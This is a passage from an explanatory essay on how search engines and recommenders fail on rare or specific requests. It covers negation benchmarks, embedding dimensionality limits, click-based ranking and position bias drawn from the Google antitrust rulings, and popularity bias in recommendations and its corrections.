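*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested how search systems handle negation, using 2,556 pairs of documents that differ mainly in a negation. In one document, for example, cheaper alloys replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", while in its pair they replaced it throughout both countries. For each document, paid workers wrote a query that the other document could not answer, without using any word that appeared in only one of the two. A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ordering succeeds 25 percent of the time. Three people who each tried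 ten pairs made no mistakes.

An embedding retriever ranks document A above document B if the query's vector has a positive dot product with A's vector minus B's. Two similar queries usually give dot products with the same sign, so the same document comes first both times and the pair scores zero. Scores below 25 percent therefore don't show that the systems reverse the meaning of negation.

Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer systems:

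| How the system compares a query with a document | Best score in 2023 | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for each text | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| One vector for each token | 19.7% | 19.8% (same model) |
| A network that reads both texts together | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| A language model that puts a list of documents in order | – | 77.3% |

The 39 percent belongs to a single model, GritLM-7B. The next best single-vector model, from OpenAI, scored 22.6 percent.

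Part of the cause is that the standard collections of search queries used for training contain little negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained one single-vector model on NevIR examples, and its score rose from 11 to about 50 percent. But it did no better on another test, whose queries exclude something, as in "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The model may have learned patterns specific to NevIR rather than negation in general. The training also damaged ordinary search, because the model stopped matching exact names and substituted documents about other well-known people. Stopping the training at a better point reduced this damage and lowered the NevIR score by only about one point.

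Newer embedding models haven't solved the problem. Abrishamchian and colleagues had a language model edit documents so that they contradicted one of their original claims. For each retriever, they compared the scores of the original and the edit whenever both ranked in its top 1,000 results, which gave about 29,000 to 47,000 pairs per retriever. When an edit changed less than 2 percent of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58 percent of pairs and a recent Jina model did so in 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. BM25 did so in 84 percent. These results are better evidence against the embedding models than for BM25, which doesn't account for negation and may score the originals higher simply because they are shorter or share more words with the query.

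A model can ignore a negation without favouring the common answer. When single-vector models failed on the NevIR benchmark in 2023, they ranked the document with the negation first about as often as the one without it. A bias towards the common answer can develop afterwards, because a query that has lost its "non" is identical to the common query and the rest of the system handles it the same way.

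Naming an unwanted thing in a query can make a search system worse at excluding it. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) tested four systems that find sound clips, comparing queries such as "male speech without a female voice" with shortened versions such as "male speech". All four were worse at ranking the unwanted clip below the wanted one when given the longer query. The words "female voice" pulled in clips with female voices, and "without" did not fully cancel the effect.

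### Product searches with "without"

Product searches can also ignore words that exclude something. *Improving the Relevance of Product Search for Queries with Negations* (Merra, Zaidan and de Sousa Nascimento, 2023) reports that a search for "iPhone 13 cover without ring" returned covers with rings on Amazon, eBay and AliExpress. Search Engine Roundtable reported complaints that Google Shopping showed pants with pockets even to people who had used a minus sign to exclude pockets.

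The three Amazon researchers trained a model on about 7,700 queries to find the negating word and the property it rules out. It labelled 95 percent of test queries entirely correctly. They then removed any product whose text mentioned the unwanted property without a negating word beside it. For the iPhone query, the filter keeps a "ringless" cover and removes one "with ring".

On 1,000 queries from a shop's logs, the filter made almost no difference overall. A score for the top 16 results, which gives more weight to higher places, fell by 0.03 percent. It rose by 9.41 percent for the about 14 queries with "without" and fell by 13.62 percent for the about 11 with "zero", but both figures are too uncertain to support much. More than half of the queries used "less", as in "wireless", and their score rose by 0.28 percent.

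Merra and colleagues suggest that searches using "without" do badly because the word is unusual. Sellers write "free" or "less" in their product titles, so searches with those words find the right products by ordinary matching. If they are right, the problem is partly one of popularity, since the user has expressed a common wish in a rare way. The weak results elsewhere also show why a rule that treats every negative word as an exclusion isn't enough. In "anti-theft envelope", "anti" describes the envelope's purpose, and in "Spiderman No Way Home", "No" is part of a film title.

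*E-SENS* (2026) describes a more recent fix that separates the excluded part of the query and penalises documents that match it. This takes extra computation for every search and works only if the software separates the query correctly.

Demand for such fixes is hard to estimate from search logs, because the fault itself may make negation rare. NevIR suggests that people may seldom use negation in searches because it has worked badly for them before.

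### Whether a single vector has enough room

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that some losses are unavoidable. Suppose a collection has n documents and users may want any set of k of them. Each set needs its own query vector, and if the right documents must outscore the others by a clear margin, those vectors must lie some distance apart. Only so many fit into a space with d dimensions, where d is the number of numbers in a vector. The researchers prove that

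(number of possible sets) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where the right documents outscore the others by at least 2γ. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

They also built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46. Single-vector models found less than 20 percent of the correct people in their top 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score.

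The same study gives a reason to doubt that the vectors were too small. When the researchers set the vectors directly, with no language involved, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 people, yet models with thousands of dimensions still failed on a version of the test with only those 46. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the dimensions needed for the best possible margin grow only with the logarithm of the collection's size. Going from a million documents to a billion raises the requirement by about half.

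In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how much room the document vectors in real systems leave for accurate search. For 20 datasets, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to compute the best vector they could for each query. On nearly all the datasets, those vectors found at least 95 percent of the right documents, while the models' own query vectors rarely found more than half. One model learned its LIMIT training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the right documents for new ones, though it had seen all 46 people in training. It had memorised its examples without learning the general rule, which is a different problem from a lack of room or a bias toward popular queries.

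Search systems that represent a query as a single vector have limits on more complicated queries. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied queries that join several conditions, each with several acceptable alternatives, such as shoes that are red or pink and also leather or suede. They proved that for one family of these queries, the size of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while a set of smaller vectors can handle the same queries with far less space. On a shopping test modelled on such queries, multi-vector systems still performed about twice as well as single-vector systems after both had trained for the task.

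Vectors with too few dimensions can also make searches fail in practice. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2 percent of 500 failed product searches to this problem, but its tests used vectors of at most 384 dimensions, and it proposes a remedy for this kind of failure.

The failures on EntityQuestions seem to come from the training data, and those on NevIR from the data and poor generalisation. None of this suggests that a vector has no room for one "non" or one surname. LIMIT assigned its likes to people at random, so models' low scores on it can't come from a preference for popular answers. Popularity may still affect which queries fail when a vector really is short of room, because a model trained to reduce its average error can reduce it most by handling common queries well.

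### Instructions and rerankers

Training retrievers to follow instructions evidently doesn't guarantee that they will take account of a small word. These retrievers train on queries that come with a description of what counts as relevant, so a user can in principle write "ignore covers with a ring". Weller and colleagues found that Promptriever, one such retriever, did better than most single-vector models on LIMIT. But on NevIR its two versions scored 18.1 and 19.7 percent, below chance.

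The stronger reply relies on reranking. A fast first stage collects perhaps 100 documents, and a slower model reads them together with the query and ranks them. Language models are good at this. The 77.3 percent on NevIR came from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Today's models are much more capable and would probably score higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, read all 46 descriptions in the small version of LIMIT and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. On the same test, the best embedding model found less than 60 percent of the right people in its top two results.

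But a reranker can only reorder the documents it receives. On the full version of LIMIT, a perfect reranker behind a single-vector first stage would still miss more than 80 percent of the right documents, because they were not among the first 100. DPR's top 20 included a passage with the answer for only a quarter of the birthplace questions, and reordering could not have helped with the rest. Negation is easier for a reranker to handle. Two pages that differ by a "not" have nearly the same vector, so the first stage tends to find both, and the reranker can choose between them.

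Reading every candidate with a large model is also slow and expensive, so van den Elsen and colleagues consider the best rerankers practical only for the final stage. A cheaper way to protect rare names is to run BM25 alongside the embedding model and combine their results. BM25 can miss synonyms, and its score on the small version of LIMIT fell by 89 percent when the researchers replaced the listed likes with synonyms. But it would find a page about Arve Furset if the page used his name, and a reranker could then rank that page against the other candidates.

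## How search engines learn from clicks and what they miss about rare queries

A search engine that has found the right page for a rare query still has to rank it against other pages. Google ranks pages partly by what earlier users clicked after typing the same or a similar query. Rare queries have few such clicks, and those clicks depend on the order in which the engine showed the results, so an engine that learns from them can reinforce its own errors.

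### From clicks to rankings

Much of the public evidence on how Google uses clicks comes from *United States v. Google LLC* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. According to the court's findings, Google records which results people click, how long they hover over a result, how they scroll, and whether and how quickly they return to the results page. A quick return suggests that the page didn't help. An internal document quoted by the court says that if a page gets a positive reaction, "we figure it is good".

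Google's Navboost ranking system records which documents people clicked after each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it is "just a giant table", according to the court's opinion on remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, down from 18 months before 2017. A related system, Glue, covers the other features on the results page, such as maps and images. Another system uses about 13 months of user data to learn which words should appear on a relevant page, such as "White House" for the query "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue".

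A search engine that keeps a table of which results people click for each query can return different results for similar queries, even if no part of the system represents what the words mean. If thousands of people type "vegan cake" and click on recipes without eggs, the entry for "vegan cake" will differ from the one for "vegetarian cake". But the table has no entry for a query that nobody has typed before.

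Google's newer ranking systems fill these gaps by generalising from queries that have click data to queries that don't. The District Court found that the older systems use up to a trillion training examples and the newer ones about a billion. One of the newer systems, RankEmbed, is an embedding system that learns from search logs and human raters' scores. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president, testified that a later version of it helped most with long-tail queries, the court's term for rare ones. But embeddings can also lose a name or a "without", so a system that helps with rare queries may also return results for a different question. At the time of the 2023 trial, Google was also using large language models in ranking, but they had not replaced Navboost.

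### Why position distorts clicks

People click mostly on the results they see first. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) analysed about seven million queries sent to AltaVista, an early search engine, in 2001. The chance of a click fell roughly as r^(−1.6), where r is the rank of a page of ten results, according to a preprint of the same research, *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006). By this formula, the second page got about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth about a fortieth. The curve doesn't show how much of the drop comes from position alone, because AltaVista also tried to put better results first.

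Suppose 100 people search for "vegan cake". The first result is a popular vegetarian recipe that contains eggs, and the tenth is a vegan recipe. Ninety people look at the first result, and 30 percent of them click on it, for a total of 27 clicks. Ten people look at the tenth result, and 80 percent of them click on it, for a total of 8. An engine that ranked by raw clicks would leave the wrong recipe at the top.

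The standard correction assumes that

P(click) = P(the user looks at that position) × P(the user clicks after looking)

The engine divides each result's clicks by the chance that people looked at its position. That gives 27 / 0.9 = 30 for the vegetarian recipe and 8 / 0.1 = 80 for the vegan one, which correctly puts the vegan recipe first. When the engine trains on clicks, it can give each click a weight of one divided by the same chance, so a click in tenth place counts as much as nine clicks in first place.

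To find out how often people look at each position, the engine can swap results at random for a small share of users. In the example, the vegan recipe would get 72 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 8 in tenth. Since the recipe is the same, the ninefold difference must come from its position. The engine can combine such experiments across many queries and apply the result to rare queries, provided people read the page in much the same way whatever they searched for.

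The correction still needs clicks. If only ten people ever type "vegan cake", there is a 43 percent chance that none of them clicks on the vegan recipe in tenth place, which would make its corrected score zero. A single click would raise the score to 100 percent. A result that the engine never shows gets no clicks, so weighting cannot raise its score. The formula also leaves out other influences on clicks. For example, Roth (2019), in *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes*, mentions that people are more likely to click on a result next to a very relevant one.

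One remedy for missing clicks is to show some unproven pages anyway. Pandey, Roy and colleagues argued for partly random rankings in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* because popularity is a poor measure of the quality of a new page that few people have visited. The same reasoning applies to an old page that answers a question few people have asked. The drawback is that some users see worse results during the experiment, and for a rare query there may be few later users to benefit.

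### Google's advantage on rare queries

Rare queries make up a large share of searches. According to a Google document cited in the District Court's 2025 opinion, long-tail queries account for about one third of total volume and 90 percent of all distinct queries. The court also cites a study of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which more than 38.7 percent of queries over 12 months had been typed fewer than 100 times.

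Google receives far more rare queries than its competitors do. The court found in 2024 that Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Thirteen months of Google's user data are equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, compared 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google, Bing or both within a week. Of these, 93 percent appeared only on Google, 4.8 percent only on Bing, and about 2 percent on both. On mobile devices, 99.8 percent of Google's rare queries did not appear on Bing. The overlap would be larger over a longer period.

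Witnesses from Bing and DuckDuckGo said their engines had trouble with rare queries because they received each one so seldom. Both companies stood to gain from a ruling that forced Google to share data. But a 2021 Apple study also found that Google gave more relevant results than Bing almost everywhere, and that its lead was "particularly strong for long-tail queries".

Google disputed the importance of scale with an experiment by its expert, the computer scientist Edward Fox. Fox retrained several of Google's ranking systems, including Navboost, on roughly the amount of user data that Bing has. He ran the retrained systems on a sample of mobile queries, and human raters scored the results. He concluded that the difference in data accounted for only 2.9 percent of the gap in quality between the two engines. The District Court gave this little weight, reasoning that if Google could do as well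 with so much less data, it would have followed up the finding and stopped paying to store the rest. The court also noted that Google had needed large amounts of user data to develop those systems.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show an error in the experiment. An average score could still hide a larger loss on rare queries, where extra data should matter most. A few thousand more clicks add little for a common query, because the first few thousand already show what most people want, but ten more could change the ranking for a query with only two. Mikhail Parakhin, then at Microsoft, similarly testified that the rarer and more specific a query is, the more likely it is to benefit from scale. Even Google has only a handful of clicks for many of its distinct queries, so more users would reduce the problem but not remove it.

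Sharing data among search companies may help least with rare queries, where they need it most. In September 2025 the District Court decided that Google must give qualifying competitors the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, with privacy protections. A rare query can identify a person even without a name, and the court gives the example of someone in a small town who searches for a rare health condition. One common protection, k-anonymity, releases a record only if at least k people share the details in it, so rare queries are the first to be withheld. The court cites testimony that Google's privacy filters removed 99 percent of queries from a data set the company released under European law.

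### How similar queries drift to the same results

Search engines partly make up for missing clicks by using clicks from similar queries. Roth describes engines that group queries through shared clicks, as Fujita and colleagues' system did, and can then suggest one query in a group to a person who typed another. Users tend to find a suggestion good enough if it looks relevant, however far it is from what they first typed. Each person who accepts it makes the more common query and its results more popular. Roth argues that unusual queries therefore shift toward frequent ones, which he calls a "one-result-fits-all-queries effect".

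In the cake example, people who search for "vegan cake" and "vegetarian cake" probably click on some of the same pages. If the engine adds the clicks for both queries together, the vegetarian searchers determine the order for both because there are more of them, and the vegetarian recipe takes first place for "vegan cake". It then collects 27 clicks to the vegan recipe's 8. Because these new clicks come from people who did type "vegan", the raw counts appear to confirm the mistake.

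Position correction can break this loop by turning 27 and 8 into 30 and 80, but only if the engine keeps a separate record for "vegan cake". The error can also show up when people notice the eggs and quickly return to the results page. If they don't notice the eggs, their visit is recorded as what looks like a success.

Roth argues for the effect but did not measure it, and the experiments he cites on autocomplete, which suggests words as a person types, are evidence against it. In one, suggestions made no significant difference to people's queries or the pages they visited. In another, people used autocomplete mainly after typing half the query and when they wanted rare terms, so it seems to have helped them spell unusual words. Roth accepts that autocomplete is mostly harmless, but he is more concerned about related queries, which engines offer after a person has finished typing.

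Grouping also helps with rare wording, because a person who asks for a common thing in an unusual way gets results that thousands of others have already tested. It does harm when two queries in a group differ by a distinguishing word. An engine could look for such cases by showing the users of each query the same results in random order and checking whether they choose different pages, but this again takes more searches than many rare queries get.

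### How searchers adapt to a bad system

Users also learn from search engines. In *User Adaptation* (2008), Smith and Kantor tested how people cope when search results get worse. They paid 36 people to find good sources on 12 topics, and offered $40 more to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. They told all the participants that the results came from Google. For the middle four topics, a control group continued to get Google's normal results. A second group got results from about 300th place onward, which the software presented as the top results. A third group usually got those low-ranked results too, but some of their later queries on a topic returned better ones. One of the researchers judged the sources afterward without knowing which system had produced them.

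The groups with degraded results did not find significantly fewer good sources than the control group or take significantly longer, but they searched differently. People who always got bad results typed more queries per minute. Both groups with degraded results selected a larger share of the good sources that appeared and saw fewer repeated results, perhaps because they were less inclined to retype a failed query. Among the people who always got bad results, the bad share of the sources they selected rose by about 22 percentage points relative to the control group, though the number of bad sources did not rise. Smith and Kantor take the larger share as a sign that these people had partly lowered their standards.

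People with consistently bad results may not have been as successful as the control group. They found about 0.6 fewer good sources per topic, when the average across the whole experiment was 1.7. With 36 participants, the researchers couldn't tell whether that difference was real or due to chance. The change in behavior is clearer, and it agrees with an earlier experiment they describe, in which people using the weaker of two systems answered as many questions correctly but typed three times as many queries.

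In *Adaptive Search Behavior*, Smith (2010) calls a results list that doesn't meet the user's need a "query failure". After enough such failures, people may stop asking some kinds of question. Suppose someone searches for "vegan cake without nuts", gets cakes with nuts, and searches for "vegan cake" instead. The log still contains the first query, and the engine can learn from the rewording. Google uses rewordings to improve its spelling correction, for example. But once the person has learned to start with "vegan cake" and look through the recipes, the log contains only a common query and a click on a recipe. That may partly explain why negation is rare in search logs, as *NevIR* suggested.

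This second loop is an inference. Smith and Kantor assigned the topics, so their participants could not avoid the difficult ones, and the experiment lasted only one session. In court testimony, Nick Turley of OpenAI estimated that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT relies on long-tail queries, compared with the third of Google's volume in Google's own document. The difference is slight evidence that people ask for more unusual things when they expect a system to handle them. But OpenAI and Google may define the tail differently, and people write longer requests to chatbots, which makes even an ordinary request look rare.

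### Whether search engines concentrate attention

If engines and users both drift toward common queries, popular pages should get a growing share of attention. Researchers have disagreed about whether this happens, largely because they make different assumptions about how specific users' queries are.

For *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20 percent of pages with the most links gained more than 70 percent of all new links, while the bottom 60 percent gained almost none. But the next 20 percent grew faster than the top 20 percent relative to the links they already had.

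These counts don't show whether search engines were responsible, so Cho and Roy compared two mathematical models. In the first, people move around the web only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity. In the second, they find pages only through a search engine that ranks by PageRank, Google's early measure of popularity, which scores a page by how many pages link to it and how important those pages are. Clicks fall with rank r as r^(−3/2), and rank falls with PageRank p as p^(−3/2), so

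visits ∝ (p^(−3/2))^(−3/2) = p^(9/4)

A page that is nine times as popular as another therefore gets nine times as many visits in the first model and 140 times as many in the second. Cho and Roy then tracked an excellent new page that one person in 100 million liked at the start. It became popular within 25 units of time in the first model and after 1,650 units in the second, or 66 times as long.

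The second model assumes that the engine returns the same pages in the same order to everyone, so in effect there is only one query. Cho and Roy concede that this may be unrealistic for search as a whole, but suggest that it is reasonable for the pages that compete on a single query, such as "XML".

Fortunato and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing links and traffic for 28,164 websites. They estimated how fast traffic grows with the number of links:

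| Case | Traffic grows as links to the power of | Traffic for a site with ten times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1.0 | 10 times as much |
| Everyone gets the same ranked list, by Fortunato and colleagues' estimates | 1.8 | 63 times as much |
| Everyone gets the same ranked list, by Cho and Roy's estimates | 2.25 | 178 times as much |
| Measured, over part of the range | 0.8 | 6 times as much |

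Popular sites had less traffic than either model predicted. Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to specific queries. A query that matches one page in a thousand brings up, on average, one of the thousand most popular pages on the web. That page is the most popular result in the list, so in their model all thousand have about the same chance of a click. The researchers looked up how many pages matched each of 200,000 real queries and simulated 4.5 million searches with the same distribution of match counts. The simulated traffic agreed with the measured traffic over a ten-thousandfold range.

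The evidence has some weaknesses. The traffic figures came from people who had installed a browser toolbar and covered all their visits, including those that didn't start with a search. The study also measured traffic, whereas Cho and Roy measured new links, so both sets of data could be right. A later comparison, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018), found that search engines favoured popular sites less than the other kinds of platform it examined, while email favoured them most. But every platform favoured popular sites more than random link-following would, which counts against Fortunato and colleagues' stronger claim that search spreads traffic more evenly than following links.

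Fortunato and colleagues assume that queries vary widely, that most match few pages, and that the engine returns only pages that match. Specific queries can direct people to obscure pages only as long as the specific words affect the results. If the engine drops "vegan" from "vegan cake", the vegan recipe has to compete with every cake recipe on the web, and its prospects are closer to those in Cho and Roy's model. The assumption that engines return only matching pages was safer in 2006 than it is now, because an embedding system can return a page that lacks the distinguishing word.

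Researchers with specific needs may still search with general keywords. Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, compare services such as Google Scholar to ants that strengthen a scent trail by following it. They suspect that these services rank highly cited papers too high because they are safe choices that draw few complaints. Researchers then find and cite the same papers again, and a keyword becomes tied to a small set of them. The essay contains no new data. It assumes that researchers have highly specialised needs, and its argument works best if people with many different needs use the same few keywords, because the search engine then doesn't receive the variety that Fortunato and colleagues rely on.

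Dunivin and Smaldino propose letting users set the weight of popularity, recency and relevance for each search, and adding some randomness to the scores. They also suggest a language model that could follow requests such as prioritizing little-cited papers from outside a particular field. They would keep popularity as a factor because shared references help scientists work together and a researcher sometimes needs the standard source. A popularity setting would help someone whose keywords match both a famous paper and an obscure one that fits better. It would do little if the word that made the query specific had already lost its effect on the search, because the obscure paper would then match no better than thousands of others.

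## How recommenders favour popular items and discount stated requests

Recommenders often have no query, so the user's taste serves as the request. Substitution means offering what most people like to someone whose history shows different tastes, such as recommending chart hits to a listener who mostly plays obscure jazz. Pressing a "not interested" button is an explicit instruction that narrows the request, as the distinguishing words in a query do.

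Substitutions are harder to identify in recommendations than in the Lewis County case, where the county prints the right phone number. No page lists the songs a person would enjoy next, and the jazz listener may like some of the hits. Researchers mostly compare the recommendations with the person's own history and look for a consistent bias toward popular items.

### What counts as popularity bias

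Researchers use the term "popularity bias" in several ways, which *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate. The term can mean that the recommended items are popular on average, or that a service shows a few items far more often than the rest of its catalogue. It can also mean that the popularity of a person's recommendations doesn't match the popularity of what that person chose before. Only this mismatch suggests substitution, when a service recommends popular items more than its users' own tastes warrant. If all of a service's users love hits, it should recommend hits, even though its recommendations will then be popular and concentrated on a few items.

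An item may also be popular because it is good, so a recommender that ignored popularity would lose useful evidence. But popularity depends on exposure, as clicks on search results do, and correcting for exposure is harder when a service shows different items to different people. For example, a service might show one film to a million people, of whom 10 percent watch it, and another to a thousand fans of its genre, of whom 60 percent watch it. Dividing views by exposure would put the second film ahead, but a 60 percent rate among fans is weak evidence of how many other people would watch it.

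*Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses time to separate popularity that reflects quality from popularity that comes from people copying each other. It treats an item's popularity over the whole record as a sign of quality, and its recent popularity as partly the result of copying. This works for a passing craze, but a film that a service has promoted for years would get credit for quality it may not have.

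### How hits reach a listener with niche tastes

Developers usually train a recommender to minimise its average error over all users. In a group of 10,000 listeners, 9,900 might like 90 percent of the hits they hear and 10 percent of the niche songs, while the other 100 have the reverse tastes. A listener picked at random would then have an 89.2 percent chance of liking a hit and a 10.8 percent chance of liking a niche song.

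A few songs are weak evidence of anyone's taste, so a simple model blends each person's record with these averages. If it uses the same blend for everyone, it gets the smallest average squared error by counting the average as about 14 songs. Now a listener tries ten hits and ten niche songs, and likes one of the hits and nine of the niche songs. The model's predictions for the next song are

hit: (14 × 0.892 + 1) / (14 + 10) = 0.56

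niche song: (14 × 0.108 + 9) / (14 + 10) = 0.44

The recommender suggests a hit even to a listener for whom 90 percent of liked songs are niche. The recommendation changes only after the listener has tried about 14 hits and 14 niche songs.

The target of low average error is only part of the problem, because a better model with the same target would do much better here. Suppose it had learned that there are two types of listener, mainstream and niche, and that a niche listener is nine times as likely as a mainstream one to give each reaction typical of the niche type. Three such reactions would multiply the odds that the listener is niche by 729. That outweighs the initial odds of 99 to 1 against, so the model could switch after three songs.

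Hits can also fill a list when every prediction is correct. Suppose 80 percent of a person's plays go to niche songs, spread evenly over 400 titles, and 20 percent go to ten hits. Each hit then has a 2 percent chance of being the next song played, and each niche song has a 0.2 percent chance. A list of the ten most likely songs consists entirely of hits and has a 20 percent chance of including the next song. A list of two hits and eight niche songs would match the person's history but have only a 5.6 percent chance of including the next song. The list of hits is better by this measure, although the listener might have been happy with almost any of the 400 niche songs.

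### Measuring the mismatch

One simple measure is popularity lift:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the user's history) / average popularity of items in the user's history

A lift of 0.5 means that the recommended items are on average 50 percent more popular than the ones the user chose before. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, calculated lift for music, films and anime, using datasets of 3,000 users each, divided into three equal groups by their taste for popular items. Kowald tested two established methods. One recommends what users with similar records liked. The other, matrix factorisation, describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. The table lists the figure for the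 similar-users method first and the figure for matrix factorisation second.

| Users' taste for popular items | Lift for music | Lift for films | Lift for anime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52%, 10% | 64%, 57% | 74%, 87% |
| Medium | 82%, 17% | 37%, 37% | 22%, 35% |
| High | 80%, 33% | 20%, 22% | 8%, 13% |

In every group, both methods recommended items more popular than those in users' histories. For films and anime, the increase was largest for people with the least interest in popular items. This is partly because giving everyone the same list would produce the largest percentage rise for those whose histories were least popular. Music doesn't fit this pattern, and Kowald suggests that this is because people play the same artists repeatedly while the measure counts each artist once. In all three datasets, the people least interested in popular items also got the least accurate predictions.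 For films, the average error of the similar-users method was 0.80 points on a five-point scale for this group and 0.72 for fans of popular films, a difference that is statistically significant but not large.

Popularity lift compares only averages. Someone who watches both blockbusters and obscure documentaries could get nothing but moderately popular films and still have a lift of zero. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the whole range with a popularity calibration error:

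PCE(u) = (1/m) × Σ (τⱼ − τ̂ⱼ)²

The error for user u is calculated at m levels τ between 0 and 1. Each level has a popularity threshold that a share τ of the recommendations do not exceed, and τ̂ is the share of the user's history that does not exceed the same threshold. If the recommendations match the history in popularity, τ and τ̂ are equal at every level and the error is zero. For the listener who got ten hits, the threshold at level 0.5 is the popularity of the middle hit. All the niche songs and half of the hits in the listener's history, 90 percent of past plays, are no more popular than that. The squared difference at this level is (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16.

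Squaring the differences hides whether recommendations were too popular or too niche, so the researchers also looked at the signed differences. They tested a newer kind of recommender, a transformer that predicts a person's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. On a dataset of visits to places in Tokyo, its recommendations were about as popular as the places people had already visited. On two film datasets and one of beer reviews, its recommendations were on average slightly too niche, especially in the middle and upper part of the range.

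For films, this is the opposite of what Kowald found with older methods. The samples and measures also differ, so the two results don't show which method is less biased, only that a model trained on records full of hits doesn't necessarily favour hits. An average near zero can also occur when many users get too many hits and many others get too few.

### What the corrections cost

Pushing every user toward niche items helps those whose recommendations are too popular but harms those whose recommendations are already too niche. Schirmer and colleagues compared this uniform push with one fitted to each user. They gave the trained model artificial histories of either very popular or very unpopular items, and recorded the average difference in its internal numbers between the two. Adding or subtracting a multiple of that difference makes the recommendations more or less popular. A second, smaller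 model estimates how far and in which direction to push for each user.

The fitted push reduced the calibration error by 4 to 16 percent on the four datasets. The researchers had accepted a loss of up to 10 percent in ranking accuracy, though accuracy rose slightly on the beer reviews. The uniform push more than doubled the error on two datasets but reduced it by 10 percent on the larger film dataset.

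A recommender that matches a person's history may not match their taste. If a service has shown someone mostly hits for years, their history will contain mostly hits, and a perfectly calibrated recommender will continue the pattern. Tastes also change. In the film data that Tan and colleagues examined, about two thirds of users moved between choosing popular films often and choosing them rarely. Their method, which follows such changes, found up to 20.4 percent more of the items users went on to choose than competing corrections did.

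Other researchers have found corrections that do not reduce accuracy. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) studied people who are more active than the median user and prefer less popular items. In datasets of place visits, business reviews and book reviews, these people made up about a quarter of users but supplied 38 to 45 percent of the records. They were more common than in shuffled versions of the data that kept each person's activity and each item's popularity the same.

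To see whose data helps most, the researchers trained a model on a fifth of the users, added users of one kind, and tested it again on the original fifth. In all three datasets, adding active niche users improved recommendations for the whole test group the most. The amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because active mainstream users have nearly as many records each and helped less.

Liu and colleagues then changed the training so that active users and unpopular items counted for more. An item's weight is its popularity to the power of −β. With β = 0.5, choosing an item that has 100 users counts ten times as much as choosing one that has 10,000. They compared this method, called PAIR, with three others, using both matrix factorisation and LightGCN, a more capable model that also learns from chains of users and items. The table gives the approximate average change in recall. Recall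 is the share of the items a person later chose that appeared in the top 20 recommendations.

| Correction | Change in recall, matrix factorisation | Change in recall, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| More weight for active users and unpopular items (PAIR) | +20% | +1% |
| More weight for unpopular items only | +18% | +1% |
| Bonus for unpopular items after scoring | −20% | 0% |
| Penalty during training if scores rise with popularity | −60% | −2% |

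PAIR also reduced popularity bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and recall fell in only one, from 0.1805 to 0.1797. But the large gains came with the weaker model, matrix factorisation. On the place-visit data, it reached a recall of only 0.12 with PAIR, while LightGCN had 0.18 with no correction. Most of the corrections made little difference to LightGCN's accuracy.

All of these tests use records of choices people made from what a service had shown them. If a recommender suggests an obscure book that a reader would have loved but never saw, the test counts it as a mistake. The measured loss of accuracy from recommending less popular items may therefore be too high, and the records can't show by how much.

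### When badly served users leave

People who keep getting bad recommendations may stop using a service, and its developers then retrain the system on data from those who stayed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) examined the consequences in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*.

In a version of one of their examples, a system must give 1,000 users the same number. Half of them want −1, half want +1, and each user's error is the distance between the answer and the number they want. An answer of 0 gives everyone an error of 1, and no other answer has a lower average error. Then one user changes sides, so that 501 want −1 and 499 want +1. The answer with the lowest average error is now −1, at 0.998. Switching from 0 to −1 lowers the average error by only 0.2 percent, but it doubles the error for the minority and removes it for the majority. If people with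 larger errors are more likely to leave, the minority will be smaller in the next round of training and have even less influence on the answer.

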